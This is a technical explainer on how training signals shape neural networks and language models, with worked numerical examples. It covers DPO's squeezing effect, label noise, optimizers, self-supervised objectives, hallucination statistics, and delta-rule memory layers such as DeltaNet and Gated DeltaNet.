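Training a model to make an answer less likely reverses the signs of the usual error signals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one and lowering that of the rejected one. If a model gives "boiling", "on" and "purple" probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes "purple" down with a step size of 1, their logits change by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their existing probabilities, so "boiling" gains the most.

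| Token | Before | After pushing down "purple" | After pushing down "boiling" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 0.900 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| on | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| purple | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

"On" loses more than half its probability even though nothing in the training penalized it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely, because a reversed error grows toward its maximum as the rejected token becomes less probable, whereas an ordinary error shrinks as its target becomes more probable. DPO reduces the pressure on both answers once it has separated a pair well. Pushing down a likely answer gives a much smaller step and spreads the probability out, which helps explain why DPO often works better on-policy, with answers the model has just produced.

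In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, almost every answer they tracked became less probable during DPO, sometimes including the preferred one. But the log-probability of the sequence made up of the model's most probable token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the target answers had risen less during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90. The most probable token is not necessarily a good one, and a model that concentrates probability on such tokens is more likely to repeat itself.

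Their remedy was to fine-tune the model first on both the rejected and the preferred answers, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model lost slightly more often than it won against a conventionally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60 percent of those judged by Claude.

### Wrong labels

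Suppose a network cannot tell ten examples apart, and nine are labeled A and one is mistakenly labeled B. If the network gives A a probability p, each of the nine has an error of 1 − p on A, and the other has an error of −p. These errors sum to zero at p = 0.9, so the network is less confident in A but still ranks it first. Random mistakes can therefore do little damage to accuracy as long as the right label remains the most common among similar examples. Consistent mistakes, such as times recorded from a courier's watch that always runs fast, are worse because their errors are all in the same direction.

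The coloured-digit experiment gives a rough idea of how much random error a network can tolerate. A quarter of the labels were wrong in both the training and test sets. The network trained on grey images agreed with 73.0 percent of the test labels, while a network that recognized every digit would have agreed with 75 percent. This implies that the grey-image network put about 96 percent of the test images in the correct half of the digits.

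A network that can tell its training examples apart may eventually memorize the wrong labels. Early in training, updates from similar, correctly labelled examples can move the network's prediction for a mislabelled example towards the right answer. Once the network has learned those similar examples, their errors are small, but the mislabelled example's error is still large and eventually moves the prediction to the wrong label. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes zigzag paths of this kind for difficult examples and uses them to make better training targets for a second network. Memorization would also explain the 91.1 percent training accuracy on coloured digits, since no rule based on colour and shape could have exceeded about 85 percent.

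Wrong labels are hard to separate from useful counterexamples, which are correctly labeled but rare, because both keep a large error after the network has learned the common pattern.

### Batches, optimizers and moving features

DeepSeek's batches contain 100.6 million tokens, so each token has a weight of about one in 100 million in the average gradient. The update's effect on any other answer is an average of error times K over the batch, and contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. In some of the stuck models in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, the gradients from ordinary examples and counterexamples had a cosine similarity near −0.9, where −1 means exactly opposite. The average of two such gradients of equal length would be only 22 percent as long as either one.

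Averaging still leaves the step proportional to the errors. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, does not. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves the weight by

η × m / √v

plus a tiny constant in the denominator. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies both m and √v by ten, so the step is almost unchanged. A weight whose gradients are small but consistent can therefore move as far as one whose gradients are large, and K no longer predicts the influence between examples unless each weight's contribution is adjusted for its own divisor.

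Muon splits the update to a whole weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that this changes the order of learning. In a two-layer linear network trained with a simplified Muon, the two layers' weights for a regularity, a and b, grow at a constant rate whatever its strength s, so their product reaches s in a time proportional to √s. The network learns all the regularities at once and finishes the weak ones first, the reverse of Saxe's order. Saxe's result is therefore a poor guide to models trained with Muon, such as DeepSeek's.

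Whether this is an improvement depends on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of digits, placing it so that its position revealed the correct label. When the pixel was faint, plain gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did. When it was bright, gradient descent relied more on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both the pixel and the shape.

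In another experiment, a network translated four numbers between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. With plain gradient descent, the network learned a shared representation that also worked for the other 35, whereas with simplified Muon it memorized the 14. These toy tasks show that the optimizer can change what a network learns from identical errors, but nobody has shown the same harm in a large language model.

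The features also change during training. In the example with two inputs and one hidden unit, the update raised K between the inputs from 0.25 to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the same error would now have a 40 percent larger effect on the other answer. K stays fixed only in an idealized limit, in which the layers are infinitely wide and each weight barely changes. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that such a network is limited to the similarities it started with. With squared error, training it amounts to applying the delta rule to a very large layer of fixed features, much as in Rosenblatt's perceptron with its random first layer.

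Pezeshki's proof relies on this limit. Ren and Sutherland need only a weaker assumption, that the relative influence of examples on one another stays fairly stable, which they checked for digits and for language models. In Saxe's networks, the stages occur entirely because the features change during training.

How far features move also depends on the output error. Ren studied this in networks that get a new output layer for a new task. Training that layer first, with the layers below it frozen, reduces the error, so the old features change less when training of the whole network begins. A developer can therefore control how much of the earlier learning is disturbed by choosing how long to train the output layer alone.

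## Targets taken from the data itself: self-supervised learning since 2013

Next-token prediction turns unlabelled text into a set of labelled examples. Split into six tokens, "The kettle is on the stove" gives five examples. The target for "The" is "kettle", the target for "The kettle" is "is", and so on. The network can process all five at once and produce an error for every token in the vocabulary at each position, as long as no position has access to the tokens after it.

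During pretraining, the context is always the original text. If the model gives "purple" a high probability after "The kettle is", the next example still begins "The kettle is on". The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes during pretraining, although it must when it generates text.

Researchers had trained networks to predict words before, but the approach became popular in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a small network that predicts a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar weights, so a word's weights roughly describe its meaning, even though no one has labelled the text.

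### An error that remains at the optimum

Suppose that in the training text "The kettle is" continues with "boiling" 70 percent of the time and "on" 30 percent of the time, and that nothing earlier in the text shows which is coming. The best possible model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its error is still nonzero on every example.

| Next token in the text | How often | Error on "boiling" | Error on "on" | Loss |
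|---|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 70% | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.36 |
| on | 30% | −0.7 | +0.7 | 1.20 |

The average error is zero, since 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the model gave "boiling" a probability of 0.9 instead, the average error on that word would be 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.2, and training would lower the probability. Individual errors still remain at the optimum, and they cause the kind of noise that Widrow and Hoff calculated for Adaline.

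The average loss is 0.61 at the optimum and 0.76 for the overconfident model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the general identity that the loss equals the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable that token is from the context, plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Here the entropy is 0.61 and the overconfident model's divergence is 0.15, and training can reduce only the divergence.

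The entropy depends on how much of the text the model can use. More context never increases it, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He", which should continue with "his mind". The language models of the 1980s and 1990s often used only the previous two words, here "out of", so they could only guess between "her" and "his". A model that can use the whole sentence has almost no uncertainty left.

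Today's models may be close to this floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte of text for contexts of 512 bytes, while the best model measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, about 93 percent of that model's loss was unavoidable. But the paper extrapolates the floor from the losses of released models, so the estimate could be wrong if the trend changes.

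### What helps prediction

Anything a model learns that makes the next token easier to predict lowers its loss. Grammar helps it predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and geography helps it predict "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". Style helps because a legal contract and a text message continue differently. If a writer has already written "would of" for "would have", a good predictor also raises the probability of further mistakes.

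Shortcuts also help if they work often enough. In the training text of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, larger countries tend to appear more often. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of a country's area and its number of mentions. A model could therefore often pick the larger of two countries by picking the one that appeared more often in its training text.

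The loss does not depend on whether the text is true or would be useful as an answer. If 60 percent of the pages on a subject repeat a myth, the model minimizes its loss by giving the myth a probability of 60 percent. A question on a web page may be followed by another question, and a model trained only on such pages learns to continue a question with another question.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only on true statements would still state falsehoods. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. The words "was born on" are nearly always followed by a date, so the model minimizes its expected loss by spreading probability over all the dates, and a date sampled from them will almost certainly be wrong. "I don't know" would be a better answer, but it seldom follows those words in the text.

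Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a pretrained model will make such errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of items seen once to estimate how often the next item will be new. It assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that statements it gives a 70 percent probability are true 70 percent of the time. Pretraining favours calibration because, if the model gave a group of answers too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the loss. They note that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

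The argument does not explain errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that it therefore leaves unexplained why models invent references to books and articles, since other texts cite many books and articles repeatedly. A network trained by gradient descent may need many more than two exposures to store a fact.

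### How often a fact must appear

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how models learn and forget facts. They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. In one condition, the same passage appeared ten times, 100 updates apart. Each time, the probability the model assigned to the invented facts jumped, then declined as the model trained on other text. The decline gradually slowed. The model lost about as much of the gain between the 10th and 100th updates afterward as between the 100th and 1,000th.

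Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases but faster forgetting, and the two ended at a similar level. A model with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion, but a model late in pretraining gained no more than it did earlier. Chang and colleagues hypothesize a "learnability threshold" beyond which exposures are so far apart that each gain disappears before the next one, and the model never learns the fact, however long it trains. They base this partly on extending the measured decline beyond the end of the experiment.

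In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. A model of about 40 million weights rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

They also trained the model with a 4-bit number format, which needs less computing power but makes arithmetic less precise. Its loss on ordinary text was only about 2 percent higher, but it needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. The average loss can hide this difference because it counts every token equally. In a version of the experiment with only biographies, the most frequently mentioned ninth of the people accounted for half of the tokens that stated facts, so errors about rarely mentioned people hardly affected the average.

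The number of weights also limits how much a model can learn. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks of up to 500 million weights on similar biographies. The networks stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight after 100 times. One biography contains roughly 48 bits apart from the name, so a fully trained network with 100 million weights could hold about four million of them. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a higher figure, 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight, but it used synthetic sequences and a different measure.

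When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk to the training data for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge the model stored after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. When they also put a special token at the start of every useful text, the amount fell by only a factor of 2. The name of a reliable website might serve the same purpose in real data.

These experiments used small networks and artificial facts, but size and frequency have the same influence in real models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Across 16 models from four families, the number of weights and the frequency of the topic in the training data explained 60 percent of the variation in recall.

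For the most capable models, missing facts may no longer be the main problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models could supply each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95 to 98 percent. The researchers then asked four questions about each fact, two in the reverse direction, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered every question correctly more than half the time. By this standard, the models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts without reasoning first.

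Next-token prediction offers a partial explanation for why models can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. A model might correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to say which band played its first gig there. A sentence that names the band first trains the model to predict the club from the band, not the reverse. In multiple-choice tests, however, the models recognized the right answers to reverse questions as well as those to direct ones, so the information was not entirely missing. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the results may be worse for facts from obscure sources.

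### Other parts of the data as targets

A training program can also hide tokens other than the next one. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in words hidden at random, using the text on both sides. In "The ___ is boiling", the words after the gap help to identify "kettle". Using both sides is useful for analysing text that already exists, but the method does not directly teach a model to write from left to right. BERT's training also hid only about 15 percent of the tokens at a time, so each pass over a text produced far fewer errors to learn from than next-token prediction would.

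Contrastive learning uses pairs that belong together, such as photographs and their captions. The network turns each photograph and caption into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives each photograph-caption combination a similarity score. Suppose a photograph of a kettle scores 2 with its own caption, 1 with a caption about a dog and 0 with one about a bridge. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The true caption is the target, so the error signals are +0.33, −0.24 and −0.09. This is the same calculation as in next-token prediction, with the captions in the batch in place of the vocabulary. One drawback is that a second caption about a kettle in the same batch would count as wrong, even if it fitted the photograph.

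A third approach is to predict the network's own representation of the hidden part. If a network has to reconstruct a hidden patch of a tree, every misplaced leaf adds to the error, although nothing in the rest of the picture shows where the leaves are. A representation can leave such details out. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed a design based on this idea, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder represents the visible part, another represents the hidden part, and a predictor predicts the second representation from the first. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) lists later versions for images (2023) and video (2024).

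### Why representations collapse

Letting the network leave out unpredictable details creates a problem, because a representation that leaves out everything is the easiest to predict. *BiJEPA* (2026) explains that if gradients flow through both encoders, the network can minimize the loss by outputting the same numbers, such as all zeros, for every input, which is called representation collapse.

Suppose the visible part of an input is 1 and the hidden part is 2. Both encoders multiply their input by the same weight w, and the predictor multiplies the encoded visible part by p. The prediction is pw and the target is 2w. If w and p both start at 1, the error is 1. The right solution is to increase p to 2.

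If gradient descent can also change the target, it lowers the loss partly by shrinking w. At a learning rate of 0.1, w falls to 0.9 in the first update while p rises to 1.1. After 100 updates w is about 0.2, and w, the loss and the representation all continue towards zero.

The usual remedy is to treat the target as a fixed number when computing the gradient, which researchers call a stop-gradient. The first update then raises both w and p to 1.1, because a larger w brings the prediction closer to the target. Both weights eventually reach 2, where the prediction and the target are both 4. Many systems also produce the targets with a copy of the visible part's encoder. After each update, the copy moves a small fraction of the way towards the original, so the target cannot quickly shrink to match the prediction.

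Neither remedy removes the trivial solution. In the example, if both weights started at 0, they would stay there even with a stop-gradient. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analysed what happens near this point early in training. It found that some influences make each feature of the representation grow while others shrink it, and that the number of features for which growth outweighs shrinkage determines how varied the representation can become. The theory correctly predicted when collapse would occur in more than 800 configurations, all of them networks for tabular data. It is not yet known whether it predicts collapse equally well in large image or video models.

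*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) objects that these remedies look like a hack, because they change the training procedure while leaving a loss that a useless network can minimize. Other methods change the loss. Some penalize representations that vary too little between inputs, or whose components repeat the same information. Contrastive learning also discourages collapse, because identical representations would give every caption the same score. With three captions, the loss would then be 1.10, compared with 0.41 in the kettle example. Developers can also use a frozen, pretrained target encoder, as in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026). Freezing the encoder prevents its targets from collapsing, but also from improving during training.

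### Distillation from a teacher

A trained network can also supply targets for another one. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's full probability distribution over the next token instead of a single correct token. The table compares the error signals for a student that has not yet learned how "The kettle is" usually continues. In this example, the next token in the text is "boiling".

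| Token | Student | Text | Error from the text | Teacher | Error from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 0.40 | 1 | +0.60 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| on | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.29 | +0.09 |
| purple | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.01 | −0.39 |

The text treats "on" and "purple" as equally wrong, so both become less probable. The teacher's target also shows that "on" is a common continuation and "purple" a very rare one, so the probability of "on" should rise. The student could learn this from the text alone, but only by averaging over many sentences. With distillation, the student's error is zero on every example once it matches the teacher, whereas training on text alone brings the error to zero only on average, even at the optimum. However, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

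Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularized the method in 2015. They divided the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which makes small probabilities larger and so gives them more influence on training. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

A developer can run the teacher on the training text once and save its probabilities, but with the vocabulary of the larger K2 models and two bytes per probability, a trillion tokens would need about 500 petabytes. The developer can instead save only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tests such shortcuts. In DeepSeek's on-policy distillation, teachers assess text that the student generated, so the probabilities can't be saved in advance.

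### Adding rewards to pretraining

Ordinary text rarely shows the thinking behind it, so it provides few targets for a model's reasoning. In 2025 two groups tried to fill this gap with rewards. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* has a model reason before predicting the next token and rewards it only if the prediction matches the text. Such a reward favours the most common continuation over calibrated probabilities. In the kettle example, if a match is worth 1, predicting "boiling" every time gives an average reward of 0.7, while predicting "boiling" and "on" in their true proportions gives only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

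Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, avoid this by rewarding a piece of reasoning according to how much it helps:

reward = ln(probability of the actual next token with the reasoning) − ln(its probability without the reasoning)

A slowly updated copy of the model supplies the second probability. If reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If reasoning makes the model overconfident, changing the probabilities for "boiling" and "on" from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1, the average reward is −0.15. The text still provides a target for the prediction but not for the reasoning, which receives only a score.

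On mathematics and science tests, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 30.3 percent before the extra training. Continued next-token training on the same text raised the average to 30.9 percent, while RLP raised it to 36.0. After all three versions went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they averaged 39.3, 39.9 and 42.5 percent, so RLP kept a smaller advantage.

Results for a larger model are harder to interpret. RLP raised the average score of a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but lowered its scores on two mathematics tests, one of them from 70.6 to 57.2. After later training, the RLP model scored higher than the ordinary model on both tests. On one broad test of knowledge, RLP raised the score from 54 to 79 percent, while ordinary later training alone raised it to 74. Much of RLP's immediate gain on that test may therefore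 come from better use of what the model had already learned, which later training also improves.

A low next-token loss still helps when most of the later training uses rewards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with a lower pretraining loss earn higher rewards after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Pretraining contributed most to final performance when the total training budget was small, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget.

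## The delta rule as a memory update inside language models, 2021–2026

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still use information from earlier in the same text, such as a character's name. Most models do this with attention, which uses a stored record of all previous tokens that grows with the text. Since 2021, researchers have also built layers that replace this record with a fixed-size memory, and several of them update it by the delta rule.

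### Storing pairs by addition

An attention layer multiplies its input at each token by three trained weight matrices to produce three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The layer scores the key of every token so far by its dot product with the current query. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The layer therefore must keep every key and value, and the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length.

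Linear attention, in its simplest form, leaves out the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·q) over all the tokens so far, which equals (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. The part in brackets is a matrix, S, whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The layer can discard the separate keys and values and add one term to S at each token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that, apart from a normalizing step, this memory is the same one Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 as fast weights. Fast weights are a memory matrix that the network rewrites as each new input arrives, while the trained weights, called slow weights, stay fixed. S acts as a single layer of linear units with the key as its input. The update is Hebb's rule with the output held at the target, so it adds the same amount whatever S already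 contains.

Suppose a key has length 1 and each value is a single number. If the layer stores 3 under this key and later stores 5 under it, a query equal to the key returns 3 + 5 = 8, which is neither of the stored values.

Different keys also interfere if they overlap. Keys avoid overlap only if they are at right angles to each other, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 such keys. Schlag and his colleagues tested this limit by giving networks a list of key-value pairs and then having them retrieve one of the values. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while ordinary attention had trouble only above 500.

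### Reading before writing

Their remedy was to read the memory before writing to it. The resulting network, DeltaNet, uses the update

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The layer reads the value stored under the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes the difference. This is the delta rule with the new value as the target, the stored value as the output and the key as the input. For each token, the layer computes the learning rate β, called the write strength, as a number between 0 and 1.

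If the memory holds 3 and the new value is 5, the difference is 2. A write strength of 1 adds the full difference, so 5 replaces 3. A strength of 0.5 adds half the difference, giving 4, and a strength of 0 leaves the memory at 3.

The delta rule does not stop interference between overlapping keys. Suppose the first key is (1, 0) and the second is (0.6, 0.8), so both have length 1 and their overlap is 0.6. The layer stores 3 under the first key and then 5 under the second, with a write strength of 1.

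| Query | Stored value | Read after addition | Read after the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | 3 | 6 | 4.92 |
| Second key | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |

The delta rule stores the newest entry correctly but still damages the older one, though less than addition does. Adaline's operator could repair such damage by going through the patterns again, but a DeltaNet layer processes each token only once.

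Schlag and colleagues also trained language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per word, so lower is better. In models of about 90 million weights, linear attention scored 33.0 with addition and 31.5 with the delta rule, compared with 29.6 for an ordinary transformer. The difference between the two rules was much greater when the models carried their memory across whole articles instead of resetting it every 384 words. The additive model then scored above 260, while the delta-rule model, DeltaNet, scored 29.4. A different transformer scored 30.1 with a record of recent tokens eight times the size of DeltaNet's memory, and 25.5 with a record 48 times the size, so DeltaNet's small memory was efficient but still lost information.

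### The memory update and the training

A DeltaNet model learns in two ways. While it reads a text, each layer updates its memory S once per token without backpropagation, and S is normally empty again at the start of the next text. During training, backpropagation changes the slow weights, which produce the queries, keys, values and write strengths. Training uses the next token of the text as its target, whereas each memory update uses a value that the slow weights have just computed.

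Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that the memory's squared error only defines how the layer writes to memory, and training does not add it to the language model's loss. Training computes gradients through the memory updates, so the slow weights change in ways that make those updates useful for predicting text.

In the example above, a write strength of 0.5 makes a later query read 4. If reading 5 would have improved the prediction of the next word, backpropagation might deliver an error of 1 to the reading. Because the new and old values differ by 2, a small increase in the write strength raises the reading by twice that increase. The error signal for the write strength is therefore 1 × 2 = 2, and training raises the write strength for tokens of this kind. If the old value of 3 had been more useful, the error signal would be −2 and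 training would lower the write strength. The layer can thus learn to overwrite a character's location when the character moves and keep it when someone merely mentions a place.

In DeltaNet, the key and value in each update come from the same token, so the memory does not directly predict anything about the next token. Zhang and colleagues pair each new value with the previous token's key, so the memory acts as a small predictor of what comes next. They also divide each step by the squared length of the input vector, as Widrow and Lehr did in their faster version of the original rule. Their layers remained competitive at language modelling and did better at adding numbers of unfamiliar length.

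### Making the rule fast enough to train

DeltaNet was little used at first because it was slow to train. Each error depends on the memory left by the previous token, so the original program had to process tokens in order. With additive updates, by contrast, a graphics processor can handle many tokens at once.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, found a way around this. They wrote the memory as a plain sum again, Σᵢ uᵢkᵢᵀ, but with a corrected value u in place of each v:

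uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₜ₎ uᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ))

In the example with two overlapping keys, the corrected values are 3 and 5 − 3 × 0.6 = 3.2. The formula needs only the overlaps between keys, which a processor can compute in parallel. The program divides the text into short chunks, finds all the corrected values in a chunk with a few matrix multiplications, and passes only the memory from one chunk to the next. This gives the same result as updating token by token.

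This made it practical to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table compares it with a transformer and Mamba, which, like DeltaNet, has a fixed-size memory. The last column gives accuracy at extracting facts from web pages, which requires exact recall of the text.

| Model | Perplexity | Average on common-sense tests | Web-page extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 50.9% | 66.6% |
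| Mamba | 17.06 | 50.0% | 41.4% |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| DeltaNet with two layers of full attention | 16.55 | 51.8% | 71.0% |

DeltaNet predicted ordinary text about as well as the transformer but was much worse at looking things up. Using two layers of full attention fixed this. In a larger test with 3 billion weights and a trillion tokens, DeltaNet averaged 59.8 percent on a set of benchmarks, against 62.3 percent for a transformer trained the same way.

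### Forgetting

The delta rule corrects the value under one key at a time, so it cannot quickly clear the memory when a text changes subject. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) added a gate for this in *Gated Delta Networks*. For each token, the layer computes a number α between 0 and 1 and multiplies the whole memory by it before writing. Gated DeltaNet applies almost the pure delta rule when α is close to 1 and erases nearly everything stored when α is close to 0. Mamba2, the successor to Mamba, also has such a gate, but it writes by addition instead of the delta rule.

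The comparison of the three designs used models with 1.3 billion weights. Each model read a text of about 4,000 tokens and then had to retrieve an item hidden in it.

| Hidden item | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler | 99.0% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
| Number in ordinary prose | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random identifier in ordinary prose | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

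DeltaNet did best when the rest of the text contained almost nothing to store (first row), because it had no gate that could erase the passkey. In ordinary prose (second row), which is closer to real documents, other entries crowded the memory, and the ability to clear them mattered more. No design did well with the identifier.

Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention (2025) replaces the single gate with a separate gate for each component of the key, so a layer can keep some parts of its memory while letting others fade. One number still controls the strength of the delta-rule write, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026).

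### Separate strengths for erasing and writing

That number has two jobs, because it sets both how much of the old value the layer removes and how much of the new one it adds. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separated them. Reduced to one key and one value, with no fading, their update is

new reading = old reading + w × new value − b × old reading

where b is the erase strength and w the write strength. With 3 stored and 5 arriving, equal strengths of 1 or 0.5 give 5 or 4, as before. Setting b to 0 and w to 1 gives 8, the result of plain addition, and setting b to 1 and w to 0 empties the entry. (In the full layer, b has a component for each part of the key and w one for each part of the value.)

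This is no longer quite the delta rule. If b is 1 and w is 0.5, repeated writes of 5 leave the reading at 2.5, so the error reaches zero at 2.5 instead of 5. The layer is more flexible, but its update is no longer a gradient step on the squared difference between the stored value and the new one.

In models with 1.3 billion weights and no attention layers, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 53.1 percent on common-sense tests, compared with 52.3 for Kimi Delta Attention and 52.1 for Gated DeltaNet. The gap was wider when the models had to find the right one of several similar items in a text of 4,000 tokens, with scores of 37.8, 28.0 and 27.8 percent respectively. On the random-identifier test at that length, the older Gated DeltaNet did better than Gated DeltaNet-2, scoring 60.6 percent against 31.8. But it scored only 54.2 percent on texts half as long, which suggests that the test is noisy.

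Hatamizadeh and his colleagues also replaced the delta correction with plain addition while keeping the gates and the number of weights the same. Perplexity rose slightly, from 15.90 to 16.28, but accuracy at finding a random identifier in 2,000 tokens fell from 89.8 to 72.1 percent. This is better evidence for the delta rule than a comparison between whole architectures, because little else changed, and it shows that most of the benefit is in recall.

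Gated DeltaNet-2 also outperformed Kimi Delta Attention in experimental models with 31.6 billion weights, about a tenth of them active at any token, and a few layers of full attention. It averaged 62.7 percent across tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.3 for Kimi Delta Attention and 60.1 for Mamba-2. All three researchers work at NVIDIA, which funded the study, and the 1.4-point lead needs confirmation from another group. Other researchers are changing the rule further. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026), for instance, uses separate addresses for erasing and writing.

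Developers have released models that mix these layers with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear followed in October with the same ratio of Kimi Delta Attention to full attention. Developers keep some attention because it improves recall. On six tasks that require finding information in real documents, the small Gated DeltaNet-2 model averaged 29.9 percent without attention and 42.3 percent with attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens, while an ordinary transformer averaged 38.1 percent.

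### Learning from examples in a prompt

A user can show a language model several film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and then ask it to mark another. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) defines in-context learning as this ability to learn a new task from demonstrations in the input. The trained weights do not change. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that the learning happens through an implicit step of gradient descent, which ordinary transformers perform on the examples as they process the prompt.

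*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses an old algebraic result to trace a network's answers back to its training examples. Each delta-rule update changes a linear layer's output for a new input by the error signal times the dot product of the new input and the training input. The trained layer's output therefore includes one such term for each training example. The sum of these terms is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

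Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, followed by the new input 2. A linear unit with a weight of 0 has errors of 2 and 6 on the two pairs. One gradient step on both pairs, at a learning rate of 0.1, raises the weight by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) = 2, so the unit predicts 4 for the new input. A linear attention layer with keys of 1 and 3, values of 0.2 and 0.6, and a query of 2 also outputs 0.2 × (1 × 2) + 0.6 × (3 × 2) = 4, without changing any trained weight.

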